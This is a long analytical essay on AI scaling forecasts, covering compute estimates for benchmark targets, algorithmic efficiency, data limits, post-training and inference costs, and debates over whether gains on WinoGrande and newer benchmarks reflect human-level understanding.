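| 94% on WinoGrande | 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ | $1.3 billion to $17 billion | 2 to 4 |
| Papers that pass as human, corrected fit | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | $670 billion | 6.5 |
| Predicting text as well as people, Gwern's estimate | 7 × 10²⁹ | $3 trillion | 7.5 |
| Papers that pass as human, original fit | 2 × 10³¹ | $80 trillion | 10 |

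The argument fails for WinoGrande because, although returns are sub-linear on every curve, the gap is small enough that a large company could pay to close it, unless wrong labels put 94% out of reach. For a model that writes papers indistinguishable from a scientist's, the original fit makes the argument look decisive, because it puts the cost at $80 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the United States. With the corrected fit, the cost is enormous but not absurd for an industry over several years, especially if hardware gets cheaper.

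Spending must eventually stop multiplying, so the dispute is over whether the gap is large. Sub-linear returns make the size of the gap matter more, because a small disagreement about the target becomes a huge disagreement about the budget. Ord also limits his conclusion to current methods. People learn to reason from far less text than the internet contains, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist, and a developer who found one could use it with all the computing power the industry has already built.

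## What fits to training compute leave out

Developers make existing methods more efficient every year, so progress has not had to wait for a wholly new way of learning. A curve fitted to models with one training recipe leaves out those gains. It also leaves out the supply of text, the further training that turns a text predictor into a product, and the compute that a finished model uses on each question. Some of these factors lower the estimated compute for a target such as 94% on WinoGrande, while others raise it or shift compute to stages the curve doesn't cover.

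### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, training with it is equivalent to using three times as much compute with the old method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained in this way since a reference year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the yearly saving from a dataset of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had its size, its number of training tokens and its loss on a standard collection of text. They took Hoffmann's formula and let each parameter and token become more valuable over time:

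L = E + A/(N × e^(g*t*))^α + B/(D × e^(h*t*))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since the reference year, and *g* and *h* are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the saving in compute grows at the rate *g* + *h*.

The team compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months. The median across variants was 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The team summarizes the result as a halving about every eight months, or roughly a threefold reduction each year.

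Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000, but the dataset does not directly show a reduction that large. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the estimate, says this assumption could have made the growth rate up to nine times too high.

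A later estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function. WinoGrande anchors the scale, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. GPT-4 actually scored 87.5%, so the scale is only a rough guide to this benchmark.

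The researchers then measured what compute alone contributes, using three families of Meta's Llama models whose members share a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39. The best models also gained about 0.30 a year beyond what their compute explained. Matching that gain with compute alone would take about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

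The estimates range from 1× to 50× across the three families. The Llama 3.1 models gained the least from extra compute, so when the estimate is based on them, better methods must explain more of the overall progress, and the central estimate rises to 20×. The researchers don't know why this family differs.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median reduction between 2023 and 2025 was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. The paper's overall estimate for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

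The slopes for individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. A critic commenting on the full post saw this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so the critic withdrew that second objection. A remaining problem is that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks.

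Small models can also catch up faster because they can learn from the output of larger ones. The first model to reach a new level has no such output to learn from, so MIRI's figure is the wrong one for estimating when a model will first reach that level.

The yearly saving makes a large difference to forecasts. Finnveden's 2023 update put a normalised average of 95% about three orders of magnitude of compute beyond GPT-4. Suppose developers keep training compute fixed and rely on better methods alone. With a yearly saving of *s*, a gap of 1,000× takes

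years = ln(1,000) / ln(*s*)

At 3× a year, that is 6.91/1.10, or 6.3 years. At 6× it is 6.91/1.79, or 3.9 years.

| Yearly saving | Years with compute fixed | Years if compute also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 20× | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Falling chip prices would shorten the times in the middle column, since the same spending would buy more compute. The tenfold software saving that Finnveden allowed for in 2020 equals about two years of progress at 3× a year.

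The middle column also assumes that researchers would keep finding ways to save compute without larger computers to test them on. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If developers stopped buying hardware, better methods would probably arrive more slowly too.

### Savings that grow with scale

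None of this answers the objection in Ord's essay for Forethought that such efficiency gains don't make the curve less steep. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, both before and after adopting a method that cuts the compute needed to a third.

He is right about the exponent, but the savings in compute compound. If they grow 3× a year, they provide enough effective compute for one such halving in about four years. At 6× a year, this takes about two and a half years. Progress can therefore be steady at constant compute, even though each step requires exponentially more effective compute.

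Some methods do change the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage from a better optimiser stayed constant. According to Epoch AI, extending these curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a total saving of more than 20,000×, most of it from the switch to transformers and from Hoffmann's better split between parameters and tokens.

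That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the total is very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, part of the yearly compute saving in earlier estimates came from using a few good methods at larger scales. Developers who stopped increasing compute would lose that part, and the table's figures for the number of years needed with fixed compute would be too low.

The 2026 evidence that design can change the exponent comes from much smaller savings. Besides the design that adds layers during training, Chen and colleagues tested a standard transformer whose only change was an operation that rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier one. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the saving grew with compute. If the best design raises the exponent from 0.154 to 0.162, halving the reducible loss takes 72 times the compute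 instead of 90. This is the kind of improvement Ord says is missing, though returns would still be steeply sub-linear.

### Running short of text

Compute-optimal models need more text as they grow. Simple curves predict that reaching 94% on WinoGrande will take 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the corrected fit to Hoffmann's data, that much compute would require 28 to 99 trillion tokens, and Finnveden's estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would require about 220 trillion. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on 9 trillion, and Chen and colleagues note that compute is growing faster than the stock of high-quality text.

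A developer without enough text can still build a larger model, but the gain is limited. With 16 trillion tokens, the corrected formula's penalty for limited data is 0.03, and adding parameters can't reduce it. Even an infinitely large model would only match the loss of a compute-optimal model trained with about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecast that assumes unlimited text will therefore start to underestimate the compute needed well below that level.

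Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though repeated tokens are worth less than new ones. For example, if each pass were worth 80% as much as the one before, ten passes would be worth about 4.5 passes over new text, and no number of passes could be worth more than five. Large models also tend to overfit repeated text, learning its particular wording and becoming worse at predicting anything else.

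Better designs can reduce this loss. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and compared a standard transformer with a looped one, which applies some of its layers several times. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, so the model overfits less. The looped model reached the standard model's best loss with less than half the compute. The experiment was much smaller than commercial training, so the saving may differ at that scale.

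Text written by other models, known as synthetic data, is another possible source. It can save a great deal of compute when a developer wants to copy an existing ability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A developer aiming at a level that no model has reached can't save compute this way unless a weaker model can produce text that is useful for training.

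Synthetic data can also make new models resemble old ones. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, from late 2024, relays reports that this happened with Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5.

Choosing better training text may matter more than finding more of it. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU's exam questions. Epoch AI calculates that this improvement equals a compute saving of 2× to 5× a year. The newsletter's author estimates overall efficiency gains at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and suspects that most of the gains come from better data. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

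### Training after pretraining

Two models can use the same compute for pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and still score very differently on reasoning tests. Much of the difference comes from post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and solve problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of models before post-training with the best scores that post-trained models reached from the same pretraining compute. The models without post-training were close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on difficult math problems and instruction-following tests. Their scores also fell more often as compute rose, whereas the best post-trained scores rose steadily.

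A likely explanation is that pretraining stores most of the knowledge, while post-training changes how well a model uses it over many steps. The comparison did not include WinoGrande, so it is unclear how much post-training would raise scores on it.

The largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that such training lets developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques would match a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI treats the tenfold figure as rough because the data are limited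 and the saving depends on the benchmark.

Returns to reinforcement learning diminish too, as OpenAI's o1 graphs show. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares three successive OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, on programming and mathematics contests. Each was better than the one before by about one standard deviation of human ability. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

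Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning scales poorly, and that developers will have to rely on letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that longer reasoning is often more efficient when a model can solve the task at all. But it points out that little data on reinforcement learning is public, and that methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Nobody outside the companies has enough models to compare to fit a reliable scaling law.

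The early growth could not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. In the example above, post-training starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining. At that rate, it would cost as much as pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost by more than five.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

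OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100× with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

Returns to pretraining do not seem to have fallen with GPT-4.5. Reports in 2024 said that the model, then known as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But it used only about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, a much smaller increase than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times the compute should improve benchmark scores, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On the scale from *A Rosetta Stone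 for AI Benchmarks*, tenfold compute should add 0.39, and GPT-4.5 is 0.49 above GPT-4.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model. OpenAI could have applied it to GPT-4.5 or another model of that size, but that would have taken more experiments, computing power and high-quality training problems. Competitors were already ahead in programming, so OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as it could and released that.

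The result invalidates any fit that uses a model's release date as a proxy for its training compute. GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5 on the Rosetta Stone scale, a gain that would have taken about 28 times the compute at the average rate for Llama models. On a graph of capability against training compute, a line through the two models would slope downwards, because GPT-5 is more capable but used less training compute.

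"Training compute" in this comparison means only the final run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole than GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The final run could use less compute while the search for a good training method used more. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods to larger models.

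### Paying for longer reasoning

A trained model can also use more inference compute, the compute used to answer each question, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by trying several answers and choosing one. On OpenAI's o1 graphs, accuracy also rises with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further point of accuracy multiplies the compute needed per answer.

Using more compute at inference can replace an enormous amount of training. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all users, while every answer adds to the cost of inference. At launch, o1-preview cost users six times as much per token as GPT-4o.

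Running a model on long tasks can be expensive. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of running a model by the time the task takes a human. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A model's longer time horizon may therefore be partly due to higher spending on running it.

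By contrast, Redwood Research found that the cost of work at each model's 50% time horizon had not risen relative to the cost of human labour across successive leading models. Even when it limited spending to one thirty-second of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that longer tasks naturally cost more, for people as well as for models, so only a rising cost relative to human labour would mean that developers were buying progress with extra inference.

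Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how long high inference costs will last. Ord expects them to persist because they recur with every use. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports this reply, reporting that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year. At that rate, a task that costs $240 would cost $24 to $48 a year later.

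Falling prices help most when the target is fixed. If a model can reach 94% on WinoGrande only through expensive reasoning, the same result will be cheap in a year or two. Falling prices help less when developers keep moving on to harder tasks, because the newest abilities may remain expensive. Training compute alone is then a poor guide to what a system can do, since the same model may solve a problem with a large inference budget and fail with a small one.

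## Whether benchmark gains amount to human-level understanding

Better text, further training and longer reasoning can all raise a WinoGrande score, so models may reach 94% sooner than a fit to training compute predicts. Reaching that score would not by itself show that a model understands language as well as people do. Those who expect scaling to produce human-level understanding usually base their argument on the loss and treat benchmark scores as supporting evidence.

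### The argument for strong scaling

Two sceptical writers have set out the case in detail. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities.
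4. The loss falls fast enough for models to become noticeably more capable at a feasible scale.

The third and boldest step is that a model would have to know advanced mathematics well enough to write the next page of a textbook in order to predict it. To continue a debate between leading economists, it would have to come up with the arguments they would make.

Joar Skalse gives a shorter version of the argument in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*. Next-word prediction may be "AI-complete", meaning that a system that solved it could solve every other AI problem, because people can pose almost any question as a text to continue. Models get steadily better at prediction and should at least match people, so enough scaling would produce human-level AI.

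nostalgebraist, who writes under a pseudonym and no longer endorses everything in the 2021 draft, accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Skalse lists objections to most of the argument, but wrote the post to make them better known and considers none of them decisive.

### People are poor at predicting text

The shorter version fails because models passed people at next-token prediction long ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues paid 60 people to guess each token in passages of web text, showing them the right token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection of text, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every player.

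Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a guess is, so the researchers also estimated people's perplexity. People can't give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, but they can compare the likelihood of two. Suppose someone considers one alternative twice as likely as the token that actually came next, another equally likely, and all others impossible. The probabilities must add up to 1, so this person gives the actual token a probability of 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25%.

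Shlegeris and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 to generate the alternatives, and weighted the answers to account for the tokens they had not asked about. By this measure, people did worse than the small GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because players could choose only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing. People may also know more than they can express as calibrated probabilities.

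The experiment undermines Gwern's estimate that predicting text as well as people do would take 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate relied partly on a human perplexity of 12, which Shlegeris and colleagues traced to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The study fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak language models and extended it far beyond them. If people predict text worse than GPT-2 does, language models had already matched people at this task before Gwern made his estimate.

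Models could predict text better than people while reasoning much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation, including names and facts that few people know, while a writer needs only a sensible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' wider knowledge may account for some of their lead over people in prediction, and that a good predictor may be poor at planning.

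Skalse suggests two ways to repair the argument. A model near the limit of prediction might be able to do anything people can ask for in text, or it might contain the components of intelligence, which developers would then have to extract. Both repairs move the target from human-level loss to something much closer to the irreducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach already uses such a target, because it measures how closely a model's text resembles human text rather than how well people predict text.

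### What near-perfect prediction would require

The repaired argument also applies to methods that nobody expects to work. Skalse imagines a program that stores its training text in a table and predicts whatever most often followed the same passage. With unlimited text and storage, its loss would fall to the irreducible loss. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to collect. Skalse compares scaling up this program to reaching the moon by ladder, since a ladder's height also increases reliably with the amount of material.

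The example shows that the loss has to approach the right limit fast enough to get close with a feasible amount of compute. But this doesn't mean that transformers resemble the table. Their loss on unseen text has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, while the table would give no useful predictions for most new passages.

Another objection is that predicting the words of a research paper is very different from doing the research. A reader of Skalse's post replied that online text includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments. The reader argued that the simplest program that predicts such text may well do so by reproducing the reasoning, and that one could then chain the steps together to make new discoveries. Skalse answered that training need not find the simplest program, and that a huge collection of rules of thumb might produce convincing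 text without any general ability to reason. Chess programs reached human level by searching through possible moves, although people had once thought this required human-like strategy.

Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the view that benchmark gains reflect understanding. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel presents the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello games without telling it the rules or describing the board. They could then reconstruct the positions of the pieces from the network's internal state. Learning to predict moves had produced a representation of the game, which a table of move sequences would not contain. Othello is much simpler than the world people write about, so the experiment shows only that such representations can arise.

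### Learning the right rule

Even with good data, a model may learn a rule that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Skalse gives the example of training a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only odd ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the network never has to copy a final 0 in training, and it doesn't reliably do so when later given an even number. A person would quickly notice that the task was copying.

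Skalse also uses an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who concluded that thoughts must be built from parts, like sentences. Fodor reasoned that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, and that people can understand statements that are new to them, such as "there are no elephants on Jupiter". On this view, neural networks will reach a limit because they don't naturally represent facts as combinations of parts.

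The limit is hard to establish. One reader of the post pointed out that digital computers handle discrete symbols using continuous electrical currents, so a neural network could in principle do the same. Another asked what brains have that networks lack, and noted that a model can work through a program by writing out its steps. Skalse agreed that networks could represent facts in this way, and doubted only that training would lead them to do so.

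*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* traces some failures to the way models learn to predict the next token, rather than to the transformer design. It also cites work arguing that some multi-step problems become learnable when the training text spells out each step. If so, changing the training may overcome part of the limit without a new kind of network. That would count against both the claim that neural networks cannot reason and the claim that scaling alone is enough.

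The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalise among examples like those they trained on but have considerable trouble beyond them. In *Breaking news*, an undated post, he repeats this argument and concludes that no amount of data will be enough, because the world always contains unusual cases, and that human-level AI needs a different approach. He also cites a finding that models which handle both images and text need exponentially more data for linear gains in accuracy. That finding concerns the resources needed to close a gap in accuracy, which depend on the size of the gap. His claim about generalisation is stronger, because it implies that accuracy will level off even as data increases.

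### How much ability a lower loss brings

nostalgebraist's objection concerns cost as well, but the cost of gaining abilities rather than of lowering the loss. Abilities that people care about might appear only when a model is extremely close to the irreducible loss. Suppose one of them appears only after 99% of a model's remaining reducible loss has gone. With the exponent of 0.154 in Hoffmann's published formula, that would take about 10¹³ times the compute.

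On the other hand, a model could gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a particular kind of reasoning. A model without that ability gives the right token a probability of 1%, and a model with it gives 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. The Delphi team's forecasts of loss were very good, but they missed by four times that amount. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss well without being able to tell whether a model would have the ability.

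Enthusiasts mostly relied on experience to link benchmark gains to human-level understanding, since GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that test scores showed this improvement, because a prompted model has to infer the task from the prompt. Larger models are better at that too, so some of their gains may come from recognising the task rather than doing it better. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model about one five-hundredth its size. Either prompting failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added little.

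The WinoGrande scores fit this concern. From the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to the largest one, accuracy rose by 7.7 points with 50 examples in the prompt but only 2.3 points with none, so most of the gain depended on the examples. The examples may have shown the larger model what kind of answer to give, or they may have taught it something about the questions themselves, but the scores don't show which.

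nostalgebraist expected larger models to be very useful but no "smarter" than GPT-2 in any new way, and to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. That forecast looks poor in 2026, although the models that refuted it had much more than additional scale.

### What Winograd schemas were meant to show

WinoGrande comes from an attempt to test understanding directly. In the example that gave Winograd schemas their name, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Readers easily take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first case and the demonstrators in the second. Readers seem to use what they know about permits, protests and people's motives.

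In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted questions whose answers were obvious to people but hard to find through simple patterns in language. They ruled out sentences in which the key word could describe only one of the possible answers. For example, if women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" must be the women, and if "they" were carcinogenic, "they" must be the pills. They also ruled out a sentence in which a racing car overtook a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. They thought a program would need common sense to answer questions without such clues.

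Levesque believed that the Winograd Schema Challenge would be harder to cheat than the Turing test, which programs can do well on by changing the subject or joking. *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014) later argued that a good imitation of intelligent behaviour was not enough, and that the science of AI should explain the behaviour itself and what it depends on.

Winograd schemas seemed suitably difficult at first. At the only Winograd competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 related questions. Three years later, a fine-tuned model scored 90% on the original schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, whose authors include Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense.

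Several people had predicted this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve such questions. Vid Kocijan, the review's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system to score well above chance on them.

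The review attributes much of the failure to the designers' mistaken assumption that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. The designers also decided not to ask for explanations, because these would have been hard to mark. Later researchers found that models that gave the right answer often couldn't identify the right reason for it.

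This is a convincing argument against treating a high score as proof of common sense, but it doesn't show that the models have none. The review's judgments about what models could do are also from 2022, though its criticism of the questions is less dated. In one WinoGrande sentence, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square". The sentence already identifies the tablecloths as square, so the solver needs no knowledge of tables.

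### Evidence from paired questions

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for shortcuts by scoring twin sentences in pairs. A model earned a point only if it got both sentences right, so guessing would give 25% instead of 50%. They retrained the RoBERTa model from the WinoGrande paper, and it scored 78.3% on the validation questions. On the 284 pairs whose twins had both survived the filter, it scored 71.5% on single sentences and 58.5% on pairs.

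The first drop suggests that the questions without twins are easier. The published figures imply that the model got about 84% of them right, compared with 71.5% of the paired questions. Questions without twins make up more than half the validation set, so the headline score overstates how well the model handles proper Winograd schemas.

RoBERTa's fall from 71.5% on single sentences to 58.5% on pairs is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it appears, because a model that solved 43% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would fall from 71.5% to about 57%. RoBERTa got exactly one twin right in about 26% of pairs, which means that it gave both twins the same answer and didn't respond properly to the changed word.

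Elazar and colleagues also deleted both possible answers from the sentences, which removed information a person would need. Guessing would get both sentences in a pair right about 25% of the time, but the model got 31% of the WinoGrande pairs right and 40% of the pairs in the original Winograd set. With 284 pairs, guessing could differ from 25% by a few points, so the evidence of shortcuts in WinoGrande is fairly weak. The original set had more shortcuts, probably because it had not gone through a filter like WinoGrande's.

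The researchers also tested six models that had not been trained on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer, hid the word that differed between the twin sentences, and asked the model to choose between the two candidate words. For example, the model had to decide whether the trophy was too "large" or too "small" to fit into the suitcase. All six models scored below 25% on the WinoGrande pairs. The best, the largest version of ALBERT, got 20.8% of pairs and 58.7% of single sentences right.

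Together, the two scores imply that ALBERT chose the same word for both twins in about 76% of pairs. In the other 24%, it chose different words, and it got both twins right about six times as often as it got both wrong. Elazar and colleagues describe this performance as random, but random guessing would have produced the two outcomes about equally often. The sample contained fewer than 200 pairs, so the ratio is imprecise, but the model seems to have encoded some relevant knowledge along with a strong bias toward particular words.

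Elazar and colleagues argue more broadly that common sense includes too many facts to teach through practice questions, so a model should acquire most of it elsewhere. If a model improves only after fine-tuning on thousands of WinoGrande questions, it may have learned patterns specific to this test. A prompted score of 88% is therefore better evidence of common sense than a fine-tuned score of 96%, as long as the model hasn't already seen the questions. Elazar and colleagues found GPT-3's results on the original schemas "rather impressive", but noted that its training text had included some of them.

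### Human-level scores and human-equivalent behaviour

A score of 94% on WinoGrande would show that a model usually agrees with crowd workers' answers, mostly on short sentences about people and objects, but not that it makes the same distinctions as a person. A researcher in natural language processing raised this objection with Finnveden in the comments on *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

The researcher distinguished human-level accuracy from human equivalence. Annotators read unclear questions in different ways, so some disagreement looks like noise, and a model can match their score with plausible guesses. An equivalent model would also have to respond to whatever leads people to choose one reading over another. The researcher suggested testing this by making small changes to a question, as Elazar's team later did with twin questions, or by searching for questions that people agree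 on and the model gets wrong.

Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but he thought this was the wrong standard, because people and machines work so differently that each will always be worse at something. By the time machines surpass people at everything, he argued, they will be far ahead at most things. Chess programs beat the best players in the 1990s, but teams of people and programs could still beat programs alone for years afterwards. A standard that required programs to be better in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late.

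He was interested in when AI could do most economically important work more cheaply than people. He thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be good enough for many tasks, since many existing services, such as Google Translate, are less than 99% reliable. Because benchmark designers choose difficult and ambiguous questions, he expected a score of 90% to correspond to at least 99% accuracy in ordinary use.

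The researcher doubted that such scores predict performance in real work. A journalist has to decide what is news, whom to ask and which sources to trust, and is responsible for the result. A program that writes convincing articles does only part of that job. People are often unreliable on benchmarks because nothing depends on their answers and they have little context, so matching their scores is weak evidence that a program would be reliable at work.

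Finnveden's standard makes more sense for forecasting economic effects, and his chess example is a good reason not to demand equality on every question. But a model could meet that standard without human-like understanding, as chess programs did. The researcher's tests are closer to what "understanding" usually means, and they are easy to apply to WinoGrande. One could test a current model on the 284 complete pairs, compare it with people marked the same way, and ask both to explain their answers.

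### What the results of 2026 refute

Critics could once point to many simple failures. Skalse noted that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words, which suggested it had memorised games. Patel's sceptic complained that benchmarks mostly tested recall, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Two harder tests are less open to that complaint.

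ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, the foundation had measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its Standard harness, the setup it uses for like-for-like comparisons. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.)

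FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and that Epoch AI, which maintains the test, had declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in the meantime, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't plausibly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

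These results refute the view that language models only repeat what they have read. They also refute nostalgebraist's forecast that little would come of the models' abstract reasoning, and they weaken Marcus's claim that neural networks have considerable trouble generalizing beyond their training examples. Marcus's claim is hard to test conclusively, because it depends on what counts as "beyond" and because developers may have trained their models on similar games and problems. But anyone who makes it now has to explain how the models learned to handle environments designed to be new to them.

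Benchmark gains don't show that the models have human-level understanding in general. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Marcus disputed that it was. The review of the Winograd challenge had suggested replacing short questions with larger tasks, such as reading a long document and giving free-form answers, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to such tasks, but it covers little of what people know about one another or the physical world.

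The results are also poor evidence for scaling alone. The odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 rose by a factor of more than 300 in six months, while training compute only doubles in that time at Epoch AI's estimated rate of fourfold growth a year. Based on the WinoGrande scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4, doubling the odds of success on that test takes about 26 times the compute. The tests are very different, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different companies' models, but extra training compute is very unlikely to explain most of the rise.

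On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the test with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in the model's context. The model's training was the same in both cases, so none of the 37-point difference came from training compute.

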